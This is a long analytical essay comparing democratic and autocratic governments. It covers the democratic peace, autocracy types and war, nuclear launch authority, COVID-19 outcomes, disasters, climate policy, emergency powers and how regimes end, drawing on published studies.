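Democracies rarely fight one another. Political scientists call this the *democratic peace*, and *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (Imai and Lo, 2021) quotes a description of it as "the closest thing we have to an empirical law" in their field. The finding is about pairs of countries and doesn't mean that democracies are peaceful in general. Since 1945 Britain, France and the United States have fought many wars against autocracies, guerrillas and colonial independence movements. The United States has also secretly helped overthrow elected governments, as in Guatemala in 1954.

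A peace that holds only between democracies covers a minority of the world's pairs of countries. V-Dem's latest count is 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, which form about 15,900 pairs, and only 23% of those consist of two democracies. The nine states with nuclear weapons form 36 pairs. If the United States, Britain, France and Israel count as democracies, 6 of those pairs (17%) consist of two democracies. Adding India, whose status is disputed, raises the number to 10 (28%).

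Immanuel Kant gave the oldest explanation for peace between democracies in 1795, when he argued that citizens who have to pay for a war and fight in it will hesitate to approve one. But this should make democracies peaceful towards everyone, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Other explanations depend on both sides being democratic. Elected leaders are used to settling disputes by compromise and may expect the same of each other. Open debate also helps a foreign government judge whether a threat is serious, so each side is less likely to end up at war by mistaking a real threat for a bluff.

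Sceptics think something else may cause both democracy and peace. During the Cold War most democracies were allies against the Soviet Union. They also tend to be rich, trade heavily with one another and have settled borders.

Imai and Lo asked how strong such a hidden cause would have to be to fully explain the democratic peace. They used a method that statisticians developed in the 1950s to defend the link between smoking and lung cancer. Smokers were about nine times as likely as non-smokers to get the disease, so if a gene caused both the habit and the cancer, and smoking itself was harmless, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Imai and Lo found that the hidden factor would have to be 47 times as common in pairs of democracies as in other pairs. If 94% of democratic pairs had it, for example, no more than 2% of other pairs could. They also checked rival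 explanations based on trade and open capital markets, decade by decade. They found that only financial openness in the 1980s was strong enough, and only for lesser disputes under one definition of democracy.

This makes it hard to dismiss the democratic peace as a side effect of a single other factor, but it is weaker evidence against several factors working together, and it doesn't settle which explanation is right. The pattern also has awkward cases, such as the 1999 war between India and Pakistan over the heights around Kargil in Kashmir. Both countries had elected governments, and both had tested nuclear weapons the year before. An election gives little protection if the winner doesn't control the army, and in this case Pakistan's army had planned the operation and the country's prime minister later said that the generals had misled him.

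### Party bosses, generals and strongmen

Comparing all democracies with all autocracies hides large differences among the autocracies. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) that insiders in some dictatorships can hold the leader accountable for foreign policy. Her book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) sorts autocracies by whether such insiders exist and whether the people in charge are civilians or military officers. The table gives the number of country-years of each type between 1945 and 2000.

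| Type | Who can remove the leader | Country-years | Starting disputes | Record in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine (Soviet Union under Khrushchev) | Civilian party elite | 627 | About as often as democracies | Wins about as often as democracies |
| Junta (Argentina in 1982) | Fellow officers | 294 | More often | Lost three of eight wars |
| Boss (Saddam Hussein) | Nobody; leader is a civilian | 548 | Much more often | Loses significantly more often |
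| Strongman (Nasser's Egypt) | Nobody; leader is an officer | 584 | Most often | Loses significantly more often |

Weeks argues that leaders who can be removed by others will avoid wars they might lose. Bosses and strongmen usually keep power even after a defeat, so they have less reason to avoid risky wars. Military officers are also more likely than civilians to think that force will work and diplomacy won't. Russia's invasion of Ukraine fits her pattern, since a largely unchecked leader ordered it based on bad forecasts.

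Her finding supports defenders of party rule such as Bell, because it suggests that a party elite can restrain a leader about as well as voters can. But it is based on *militarised disputes*, which include threats and shows of force and mostly kill few people or nobody. There is much less data on wars. Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016), reviewing the book in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*, point out that Imperial Japan fought four of the juntas' eight wars. Weeks counts only the Pacific War as a Japanese defeat and the other three as draws. If Japan also lost its war in China and its border war with the Soviet Union at Nomonhan, the juntas lost five of eight, a record about as bad as that of the bosses and strongmen.

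The four types also cover only 41% of the autocratic country-years. New and unstable regimes account for another 1,475 country-years, and monarchies, Iran and other stable autocracies for 1,446. More than 60% of the machines were communist, so they may have avoided risky wars because their leaders believed history was on their side. Alex Weisiger, a reviewer, ran a quick test of this and found that the result came mainly from the non-communist machines, such as Mexico and Tanzania.

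Fear of losing office can also push a leader into war. Suppose a president has a 70% chance of losing power and going to prison if he does nothing. If winning a war would save him, starting one with a 40% chance of victory would cut that risk to 60%. The war would then be in his interest even though his country would probably lose it. Hein Goemans, another of the reviewers, thinks this helps explain why Argentina's junta invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. Of the South American leaders who had lost office irregularly since 1945, 76% suffered exile, prison or death, compared with about 10% of those who left by the normal rules. General Galtieri, the president, had particular reason to fear the head of the navy, who had backed him on condition that he act on the islands. Leaders who can lose office safely have less reason to start such wars, and Goemans and Alexandre Debs think this explains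 much of the democratic peace.

Alexander Downes raises the objection that matters most for catastrophe. Weeks assumes that civilians in a machine control their army, but in two of the worst cases of the twentieth century they didn't. Under Japan's constitution of 1889, the army or navy could bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister. In 1931 Japanese troops in Manchuria started a war against the prime minister's orders, and the government could not stop them. In Germany before 1914, generals worked with almost no civilian involvement to draw up a plan to attack France through neutral Belgium. The government wanted to keep Britain out of a European war, but the plan made Britain very likely to join.

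In both countries, several bodies shared power, with no single unchecked ruler, but the army could start or widen a war on its own and punish politicians who resisted. Dividing power therefore lowers the risk of war only if several bodies must agree to start one. Each extra body that can start a war alone adds to the risk.

A party elite that can punish its leader may also do so too late. In 1962 Khrushchev, whom Weeks classes as the leader of a machine, secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba and brought the world closer to nuclear war than at any other time. His colleagues removed him two years later, partly because of such gambles. A war can also be catastrophic even when a government wins it. Weeks credits North Vietnam's success to constant consultation among its party leaders, but the war they won killed well over a million people.

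### When the assassin misses

If one autocrat's character can decide whether his country goes to war, killing him should affect whether it does. In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2009) tested this by comparing assassination attempts that succeeded with attempts that failed. People try to kill leaders more often in troubled times, so a before-and-after comparison would be misleading. But once someone has fired a gun or set off a bomb, whether the target dies is largely luck. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off, because bad weather had forced him to catch a train instead of flying. In 1976 a grenade bounced off Idi Amin's chest and killed bystanders.

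In the 2007 version of the paper, Jones and Olken list 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. The attackers used their weapons in 251 of them, and 59 leaders died. The leaders who died and those who survived had governed under similar conditions, including how democratic their countries were and whether those countries were at war.

Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy within a year when an attempt to kill an autocrat succeeded than when it failed. Later changes of leader were also 19 points more likely to follow the rules. Killing a democratic leader affected neither outcome. This agrees with the same economists' finding that leaders' deaths in office affect economic growth only in autocracies.

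The results for war are weaker. A leader's death had no detectable effect on whether a new war began. It made existing small conflicts more likely to intensify and may have hastened the end of large wars, but both estimates rest on few cases. Jones and Olken suggest that the finding on new wars, taken literally, means the First World War might have begun even if the assassin had missed Archduke Franz Ferdinand. But an average over many countries can't show what would have happened in one exceptional crisis, and new wars are so rare that the test could easily miss an effect.

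Assassination is still not a promising way to prevent war. Three-quarters of serious attempts fail, and failures seem to make democracy slightly less likely, so an attempt has little net effect on average.

### Iraq in 2003

The United States had most of the checks that pluralists recommend when it invaded Iraq in 2003. Only Congress can declare war, and it debated the use of force publicly and voted on it. The intelligence agencies disagreed in writing. State Department analysts doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and Energy Department experts thought the aluminium tubes cited as evidence were meant for ordinary rockets. The press was free, UN inspectors in Iraq found no stockpiles, and close allies such as France and Germany objected openly.

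In October 2002 the House of Representatives approved the use of force by 296 votes to 133, and the Senate by 77 to 23. There were several reasons why these checks failed:

- **Information.** The administration controlled the secret evidence and presented the alarming parts in public. Members of Congress could read the dissents in a classified report, but few did.
- **Timing.** The vote came less than four weeks before congressional elections and 13 months after the attacks of September 11, when opposing a popular president looked dangerous.
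- **Delegation.** Congress left it to President Bush to decide whether and when to attack. By March 2003 the troops were in place, and members had already given up their best chance to refuse.
- **Courts and allies.** A federal appeals court declined to rule on a lawsuit to stop the war. The UN Security Council would not endorse the invasion but couldn't prevent it, and when Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from its territory, they went in from the south.

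Weeks's theory suggests a further reason. Fear of punishment for losing deters leaders from wars they expect to lose, and hardly anyone doubted that American forces would defeat Iraq's army, as they did when they took Baghdad in three weeks. The harm came from the insurgency and civil war that followed, which critics had predicted but few voters were thinking about in 2002. As a state grows stronger and able to do more harm, more wars look easy to win, so this restraint weakens.

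Voters eventually reacted. They re-elected Bush in 2004, but gave his opponents control of Congress in 2006, and in 2008 elected a president who had opposed the war. American troops left at the end of 2011. Estimates of how many Iraqis had died because of the war by then range from about 100,000 to 500,000.

The Iraq War is strong evidence that pluralist institutions can approve a disastrous invasion, but it killed fewer people than the threshold of millions. Vietnam is more damaging to the case for pluralism. Congress authorised force there in 1964, with only two votes against across both houses, after a reported attack on American ships that almost certainly never happened. Iraq's earlier wars are evidence against authoritarian government, since Saddam Hussein attacked Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990 and nobody could overrule him. The war with Iran lasted eight years and killed several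 hundred thousand people.

### Who can order a nuclear strike

The president of the United States alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and there is no legal check on this decision, which could kill more people than any other. He may ask his military leaders for advice, but they must transmit and carry out his order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* notes that he can order a first strike without consulting Congress. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but they would have minutes to decide whether it was illegal. The president still had this authority in 2026, when the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* described how the government was replacing many of the roughly 250 systems that support it.

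President Truman introduced this arrangement to restrain his generals. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it to a 1948 policy paper and finds that it rests largely on tradition. Since the 1960s, electronic locks have also prevented officers from using the weapons without permission. These measures make an unauthorised launch much less likely, but they don't stop a reckless president from ordering a launch.

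Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff are also thought to have briefcases for sending launch orders, but nobody outside the government knows whether either man could block one. In China, the weapons come under the Central Military Commission, a party body that Xi Jinping chairs. It is not publicly known whether Xi needs the other members' agreement. In October 2025 the party expelled one of the commission's vice-chairmen and eight other senior officers. Unlike the United States and Russia, China officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but Dumbacher expects it to have about a thousand warheads by 2030.

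Defenders of the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons say there may be no time to consult anyone. A Russian missile would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and detecting it and checking the warning would use much of that time. This is a good argument about retaliation, though a weaker one for a country whose submarines can survive an attack and retaliate later. It hardly applies to a first strike that the president has days to consider. Some members of Congress have proposed requiring congressional approval for a first strike, but the bills have little support. A stronger objection to requiring approval is that allies without nuclear weapons rely on the American threat to use them first, and the threat is less believable if a legislature might say no. Delay is also more dangerous where nuclear weapons favour whoever strikes first, which is the vulnerability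 that Bostrom describes.

For this one decision, pluralist government loses its main advantage but still has more leaders, which is a disadvantage. At the average lengths of rule in Rizio and Skali's data, a democracy would have 17 leaders a century and an autocracy 11. If each leader had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ordering an unjustified strike, the chance of at least one such order in a century would be 1.7% in the democracy and 1.1% in the autocracy. If autocrats were twice as likely as democratic leaders to order one, the autocracy's risk would be 2.2%.

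Informal checks have mattered under both kinds of government. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. In 1974 the American defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from President Nixon, though he had no legal power to block a launch order. Such checks depend on people who are willing to question the leader, and a free society probably produces more of them.

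### Which governments seek the weapons

For years, studies found that democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to try to build nuclear weapons. In *Making It Personal*, Way and Weeks (2014) argued that these studies had missed an effect of regime type because they didn't separate personalist autocracies from other autocracies.

In a 2012 draft covering 1946 to 2009, Way and Weeks found that personalist regimes spent 5.4% to 7% of their years pursuing nuclear weapons, compared with 2.1% to 2.7% for other regimes, depending on the list of programmes used. After they controlled for neighbours, military resources and income, the odds of pursuing the weapons were about five or six times as high under personalist rule. Some personalist rulers spend decades pursuing the weapons without success, which inflates these figures, so Way and Weeks also looked only at when programmes began.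 Personalist regimes were still more likely to start one, but this evidence is less certain because it rests on just 15 to 17 programmes.

Their explanation is that a personalist ruler wants protection from foreign attack but fears his own generals. A strong army could overthrow him, whereas a nuclear programme puts military power in the hands of scientists. He also has no party or parliament to object to the cost. Libya's history gives such rulers another reason to keep their programmes. Qaddafi gave his up in 2003, and eight years later NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow him.

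Braut-Hegghammer's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* describes research finding that personalist rulers are more likely to seek nuclear weapons but less likely to get them. Five of today's nine nuclear powers (the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India) were democracies when they built their first weapons, and the only country to have used them in war is a democracy. But Stalin, Mao and the Kims did get them, and there may be no one able to stop such a ruler from using them.

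## Whether autocracies handle emergencies and slow threats better

The argument for letting one person order a nuclear strike is that it allows a faster response. Defenders of strong central authority say the same about epidemics and natural disasters, and add that rulers who don't face elections can prepare for dangers that take decades to develop. COVID-19 offers a rare test of the claim about speed, because the same virus reached nearly every country within a few months.

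### Early warning in Wuhan

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues online about patients with an illness like SARS. Four days later police made him sign a statement that he had spread false rumours. For more than a week in January, while local officials held their yearly political meetings, the city reported no new cases. The central government did not confirm until 20 January that the virus spread between people. Three days later it sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million.

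An epidemic that doubles every five days grows sixteenfold in 20 days. Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2020 that China would have had 66% fewer Covid-19 cases by the end of February if it had acted one week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had acted three weeks earlier. After SARS in 2003, China had built an online system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing, but in Wuhan local officials still controlled what doctors reported.

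A free press makes an outbreak harder to hide, but it doesn't ensure that a government will act, and many democracies wasted the warning they got. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December, but Britain did not lock down until two months after Wuhan had. Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, cite research showing that democracies waited for more deaths than autocracies did before imposing restrictions.

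### Counting the dead

Once China's leaders decided to act, they moved fast, confining tens of millions of people to their homes and opening a new hospital in Wuhan ten days after construction began. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a study of 177 countries, estimates that China had about one infection per 1,000 people by September 2021, compared with 433 per 1,000 worldwide.

Other autocracies also reported few deaths. But official counts leave out people who died without a test, and a government can shrink its count by defining a COVID death narrowly. Many researchers therefore prefer *excess deaths*, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. This measure also includes people who died because hospitals were full, and it falls when lockdowns prevent deaths from flu or road accidents.

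The choice of measure reverses the ranking. Knutsen and Kolvani compared average deaths per 100,000 people up to late September 2021. The last column is the sum of their figures for official deaths and under-reporting.

| Countries | Official deaths | Under-reported deaths | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More democratic | 116 | 51 | 167 |
| More autocratic | 39 | 152 | 191 |

Some of the under-reporting of Covid deaths was innocent. Peru's count rose from 69,342 to 180,764 after it stopped requiring a positive test for a death to be included. In Belarus, hacked government records suggest that the real toll was about 14 times the official one.

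In *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, Neumayer and Plümper (2022) tried to separate lying from weak administration. They used monthly figures from March 2020 to December 2021 and adjusted for age, income, vaccination, reported infections and government effectiveness. In the 93 countries with usable death records, the most autocratic governments left 12.7 more deaths per 100,000 people uncounted each month than the most democratic. In a country of 50 million, that is 6,350 deaths a month. The gap shrank but remained when they added estimates for 65 countries with poorer records.

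Neumayer and Plümper also report somewhat lower excess deaths in democracies, but this result is weaker. It is only marginally significant in the smaller group and disappears in the larger one. Adjusting for reported infections also removes most of the credit a government deserves for preventing infections, which was China's main achievement. If autocracies hide infections as well as deaths, the adjustment makes them look even worse.

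Country averages also give Iceland the same weight as India. The World Health Organization estimated 4.7 million excess deaths in India in 2020 and 2021, nearly a third of the world total and about ten times India's official count. If India were counted as a democracy, which V-Dem no longer does, and countries were weighted by population, the comparison would be very different.

### Regime, capacity and trust

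Rich democracies tend to have capable officials as well as elections, so either could explain their results. Knutsen and Kolvani measured capacity separately, mainly by how impartially officials follow the rules. Across all countries, they found no clear link between democracy and excess deaths. Among high-capacity states, however, democracies lost fewer people than autocracies. Capacity also reduced deaths more in democracies than in autocracies.

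The death estimates that Knutsen and Kolvani used may already contain part of the relationship they were testing. For countries without good records, *The Economist* predicted excess deaths with a model that used 121 indicators, including V-Dem's own democracy scores.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* found that countries with more trust in government and between people had fewer infections, while neither electoral democracy nor government effectiveness had a significant link with infections. It compared countries' infection rates, adjusted for season, altitude, income and population density, with 28 features of their health systems, governments and societies. If the link with trust is causal, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented 12.9% of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust between people would have prevented 40.3%.

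But the study tested the 28 features one at a time, and low trust is closely correlated with corruption and inequality. Fear may also lead people in autocracies to tell pollsters they have more trust than they do. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, extended the analysis with other data and found a larger role for state capacity. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, also found that trust improved outcomes in mainly advanced countries, and found little sign that authoritarian governments did better.

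### Leaving zero-COVID

China kept its zero-COVID policy until 7 December 2022, then dropped it almost overnight at the start of winter. The virus infected about nine in ten people within weeks. China's disease-control agency confirmed roughly 81,000 hospital deaths by the end of January.

*Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews four national estimates of excess deaths, which range from 0.71 million to 1.87 million. The estimates are based on a household survey, university obituaries or internet searches for funeral terms, because the researchers had no access to national death records. The highest estimate has an uncertainty range of 0.7 million to 4.4 million. Better evidence comes from death registers in two parts of Shanghai, where deaths rose to more than two and a half times the expected number.

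The Chinese government had nearly three years to prepare for the end of zero-Covid, and a model published in May 2022 forecast about 1.6 million deaths if it lifted the policy. Yet it never authorised foreign mRNA vaccines for its own citizens, and by late November only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. Xi had staked his prestige on the policy, as Fukuyama noted, so he had little reason to prepare publicly for ending it.

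Even so, China's overall death toll was probably low. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* estimates that 1.48 million fewer people than expected died during zero-COVID and 713,000 more died after it, or 767,000 fewer deaths overall. With the highest estimate of the later deaths, 1.87 million, the overall result would be about 390,000 more deaths than expected, although the studies use different baselines. But 1.87 million deaths is about 133 per 100,000 people, which is below the average that the more democratic countries had reached by September 2021.

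This is good evidence for early containment but only weakly supports autocracy. New Zealand and Australia also kept the virus out for most of 2020 and 2021, then vaccinated most adults before reopening. As islands, they had an easier task than China, but their governments showed that voters will accept very strict controls and that a government can end them without first exhausting every alternative.

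### Storms and earthquakes

Natural disasters provide many more cases than pandemics. In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), the economist Matthew Kahn studied 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but far fewer deaths. He estimated that a country of 100 million people would have 764 fewer disaster deaths a year if its income per head rose from $2,000 to $14,000. Democracies also had fewer deaths.

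Later work suggests that the benefit of democracy is more conditional. Anna Persson and Marina Povitkina found in 2017 that democracy was associated with less harm from disasters where public institutions worked well, but that badly run democracies did worse than autocracies. In *Emergencies*, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt studied up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They found that presidential democracies saved more lives than parliamentary ones, but autocracies did not clearly lose more people than parliamentary democracies.

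Bangladesh shows how much preparation can achieve under different governments. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people when the country was part of Pakistan and under military rule. Another killed about 140,000 in 1991, weeks after an elected government took office. An unelected, army-backed government was in charge in 2007, when a powerful cyclone killed fewer than 5,000. By then, Bangladesh had far more shelters and trained volunteers. The storms differed in strength and path, but much of the fall in deaths came from work that several governments had continued.

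### Climate change as a slow threat

Preparing for climate change requires governments to accept costs now for benefits that arrive long after most leaders have left office. Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer compared 185 countries from 1990 to 2004 and found that democracies made stronger climate commitments, but found no clear effect of democracy on emissions. Povitkina later studied 144 countries from 1970 to 2011 and found that democracies emitted less carbon dioxide only where corruption was low.

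Any government can easily promise to cut emissions, but its emissions depend on the income, industry and fuel reserves it inherits. A rich country can also lower its own emissions by importing steel instead of making it. These studies therefore give little support to the idea that autocracies do better, which Mittiga's argument for authoritarian climate measures would require. They don't show a large democratic advantage either.

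China is the usual counterexample. In 2024 it added about 277 gigawatts of solar power and 80 gigawatts of wind, more than any other country has ever built in a year. Years of stable government support made solar panels, batteries and electric cars cheaper for everyone. American policy has been much less steady. Congress passed large clean-energy subsidies in 2022 and cut many of them in 2025, and the United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice.

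In the same year, however, China began building more than 90 gigawatts of coal-fired power stations, the most since 2015. It burns over half the world's coal and produces about a third of the world's carbon dioxide. The new plants will do less harm if they run only when wind and sunshine are scarce. But the provinces and state companies that paid for them will want to use them more often, and even a very powerful central government has to deal with such interest groups.

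China's clean-energy programme also served its industrial ambitions and reduced its dependence on imported oil, so it is uncertain how much its leaders would have spent for the climate alone. Its solar manufacturers first grew large by selling to Europe, where elected governments subsidised demand. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and, under governments of both main parties, phased it out, closing its last coal power station in 2024. A 2008 law committed the country to carbon limits set years ahead, with an independent committee to report on progress.

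Long-term planning helps only if the plan is good. China introduced its one-child policy around 1980 because leaders feared overpopulation, and kept it for 35 years. By the time they ended it, the birth rate had been below replacement level for more than two decades. An elected government might never have adopted such a policy, or might have dropped it much sooner.

### What happens to emergency powers

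A *state of emergency* gives the executive extra powers and usually suspends some rights. About 90% of constitutions provide for one, so pluralist governments have a legal way to act faster. But leaders may keep the powers after the emergency ends or use them for something else.

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to become less democratic under a state of emergency. If 4% of democracies declined in an ordinary year, 7% would decline in a year under a state of emergency. An earlier version of the study put the increase at 59%. Emergencies tend to occur in countries already in trouble, and leaders who plan to weaken democracy have a reason to declare them, so some of these democracies would have declined anyway.

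Extra powers may not save lives. *Emergencies* reports that more people died in natural disasters, relative to the number affected, where constitutions gave the executive more emergency powers. Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. But the pattern was no stronger when governments had declared an emergency, so it is doubtful that using these powers caused the deaths.

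Governments also often break the rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali 2022) identified 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, about one in seven, and autocracies were the more frequent offenders. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) found the reverse during the pandemic, when unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and the risk was higher where the rule of law was better. One possible explanation is that strict laws are easier to break than laws that allow a government almost anything.

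### Which limits work

*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports that 56% of emergency constitutions require a second body to approve a declaration of emergency. About 36% of the constitutions surveyed set a time limit and let the legislature decide on any extension, up from 19% in 1979. Only 15% of emergency constitutions forbid dissolving the legislature during the emergency.

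These rules depend heavily on who controls the legislature. After a failed coup in 2016, Turkey's government declared a three-month emergency, and parliament, where the president's party had a majority, extended it seven times. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* describes how the government used those two years to purge judges and officials, close media outlets and replace the parliamentary system with a powerful presidency.

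The opposition held a majority in South Korea's National Assembly when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024. He ordered soldiers to seize the assembly, but within about three hours of the declaration, 190 of its 300 members had got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. The constitution required him to comply, but the rule also depended on crowds outside and hesitant soldiers, who gave the legislators time to vote.

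The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger form of legislative renewal, the *supermajoritarian escalator*, under which each extension needs a larger majority. If the required share rose from 50% to 60% and then 80%, a governing party with 55% of the seats could not extend an emergency even once without votes from other parties. The rule makes abuse harder, but it would also let a small minority end emergency measures during a long pandemic.

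Requiring another approval is less promising. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali found unlawful states of emergency more likely where a second chamber had to approve the declaration, perhaps because leaders who expect a refusal bypass the procedure. Courts have a poor record in wartime. In 1944, for example, the US Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Courts can be bolder in health emergencies. In 2020, courts in Kosovo and Malawi ruled against lockdowns.

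An opposition that objects to every restriction can weaken these defences. *Democratic backsliding in times of crisis* (Jelnov and Senkov, 2026) models citizens who can't tell whether a leader's emergency measures are necessary, so they look to the opposition. If the opposition protests only against a would-be dictator, people join in, and the threat of mass protest deters him. If it may be protesting out of habit, people who mostly trust the leader stay at home, and a would-be dictator may go unopposed. People who already distrust the leader will join any protest, so an opposition that always objects makes them safer.

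Legislators can also restrict emergency powers too much. All 50 American governors used sweeping powers against COVID-19, and many state legislatures then took some of those powers away. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, calls this a shortsighted overcorrection. A state that has banned its governor from closing schools may respond weeks late to the next epidemic, which could be much deadlier than COVID-19.

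### Predicting a larger catastrophe

COVID-19 killed about three or four of every 1,000 people it infected. If a virus killed one in three, most people would stay at home without orders, so an autocracy's ability to confine them would matter less. Governments would find it harder to keep nurses, lorry drivers and power-station staff at work. Governments might have to use force, but staff would have more reason to turn up if they trusted official advice about protective equipment and believed the state would look after their families.

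Early warning would matter much more. Wuhan is a worrying precedent for every country, because a pluralist government can't protect its people from an outbreak that frightened officials hide abroad. Most of the world's people live in autocracies, so the next dangerous epidemic could easily start in one.

Pluralist governments have less of an advantage in correcting mistakes when a disaster unfolds quickly. Governments had months to learn from their errors with COVID-19 and have decades with climate change, but a very fast epidemic might leave them only days. An autocrat with good information and a sound plan might then do better than a divided government, but one with bad information could commit the whole country to the wrong response before anyone could stop him.

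## How long each kind of regime lasts and how it ends

Most kinds of autocracy usually end by force, and the way a regime ends is part of its risk. Defenders of strong central authority count stability among its benefits. They argue that a ruler who expects to stay can plan ahead, and that his subjects escape the quarrels of party politics.

### How autocracies fall

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, puts the median life of an autocratic regime at 14 years, based on their data on 280 autocracies. They count a regime as over when the group that supplies its leaders loses control, so Iran had one regime under the shahs and has had another under the clerics. Military and personalist regimes have a median life of eight years. Party regimes and monarchies last about as long as the typical unbroken stretch of autocracy, which is 23 years in one of the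 datasets they compare with their own.

A country can therefore stay autocratic for decades without being stable. Serving or former officers governed Bolivia from 1964 to 1979, but Geddes and colleagues count three regimes in that time. A general allied with civilian groups ruled until 1969, a junta of top commanders ruled until 1971, and then a colonel seized power for himself.

The table shows how regimes end and what happens to their leaders. A forced end means a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion. An unharmed leader is one who avoids exile, prison and death.

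| Type of regime | Forced ends | Leader unharmed if another autocracy follows | Leader unharmed if democracy follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Over 60% | 36% | 80% |
| Military | Under half | 37% | 63% |
| Personalist | Over 80% | 16% | 36% |

A personalist ruler has good reason to cling to power, since he will probably suffer no matter who replaces him. He has usually left no strong party or professional army that could enforce a promise of immunity. Officers can return to their barracks, which helps explain why military regimes negotiate their exits more often. No type of autocracy in the data is both long-lived and likely to give up power without force.

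Fewer than one in five forced collapses led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of the others. Geddes and colleagues warn that force may not be the cause, because the conditions that make a collapse violent may also make democracy less likely. Democracy has become a more likely outcome since the Cold War, following about two-thirds of party-regime collapses and half of personalist ones. Monarchies have the worst record. Of the eight countries where one fell after 1945, only Nepal became a democracy, while Yemen, Ethiopia and Afghanistan went through long civil wars.

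Most collapses were non-violent even so, since a coup may kill nobody. The risk of catastrophe comes from the minority that turn into wars.

### When the leader dies

Every autocracy has to replace its leader eventually, and a ruler who names a strong heir gives his enemies someone to unite behind. Mao Zedong's heir Liu Shaoqi died in custody in 1969, and his next heir, Lin Biao, died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country. When Mao died in September 1976, his last choice, Hua Guofeng, faced a radical faction that included Mao's widow.

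Within a month Hua had the four leading radicals arrested, with the help of the defence minister and the head of the leaders' bodyguard. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, returned to office in 1977 and had pushed Hua out of the top posts by 1981. Hua kept a seat on the party's Central Committee until 2002. The party survived Mao's death and reversed much of his economic policy, partly because the winners had an organisation to take over and some of the losers could retire safely. But the bodyguards, rather than any rule, settled the contest. Deng later tried to set rules, including the term limit that Xi Jinping abolished in 2018. By the end of 2025 Xi had named no successor.

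Libya had no such organisation. Muammar Qaddafi banned political parties, kept the regular army weak and put his sons and other relatives in command of the best military units. After rebels killed him in October 2011, nobody could command the militias that had defeated him. Nord and colleagues count Libya as a democracy for one year after its 2012 elections. Civil war broke out in 2014, and the country still had rival governments a decade later.

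The comparison is imperfect, because Mao died of illness while Qaddafi fell to a revolt with foreign air support. A ruler's natural death is usually much less dangerous to the regime than a revolt. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found in 2016 that when dictators died in office between 1946 and 2014, the regime survived about nine times in ten. The people around a dead ruler tend to stick together, since they would all lose if the regime fell. The succession problem therefore seems to shorten autocracies less than is commonly believed. It does more damage while the ruler is alive, because it gives him a reason to destroy anyone able enough to replace him.

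### Mixed regimes and civil war

Governments that are neither fully autocratic nor fully democratic seem to have more civil wars than either. Håvard Hegre and colleagues found this pattern in 2001, using data from 1816 to 1992. A common explanation is that such governments repress people enough to cause resentment but leave them free enough to organise. Countries whose regime had recently changed were also at higher risk, but mixed regimes were more dangerous even when they had not changed recently.

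The link between mixed regimes and civil war may partly reflect how researchers classify regimes. Many use the Polity index, which scores countries from −10 for full autocracy to 10 for full democracy. In 2008 James Vreeland pointed out that parts of the index depend on whether political competition is violent, so a civil war can itself put a country in the middle of the scale. When he removed those parts, the link disappeared.

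In 2010, Jack Goldstone and co-authors published a model that forecast civil wars and collapses of democracy two years ahead, using data from 1955 to 2003. The model used only four variables: regime type, infant mortality, whether several neighbours were at war, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. It correctly classified over 80% of cases, and regime type was the most powerful predictor.

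Partial democracies with *factionalism*, where parties fight for their own group and treat politics as winner-takes-all, were by far the most dangerous regimes in the model. Their odds of instability were more than 30 times those of a full autocracy. If a full autocracy had a 0.2% chance of a crisis in a given year, one of these partial democracies would have a chance of nearly 6%. Partial democracies without factionalism were much safer, which suggests that the middle of the scale is dangerous mainly when politics divides people into hostile camps.

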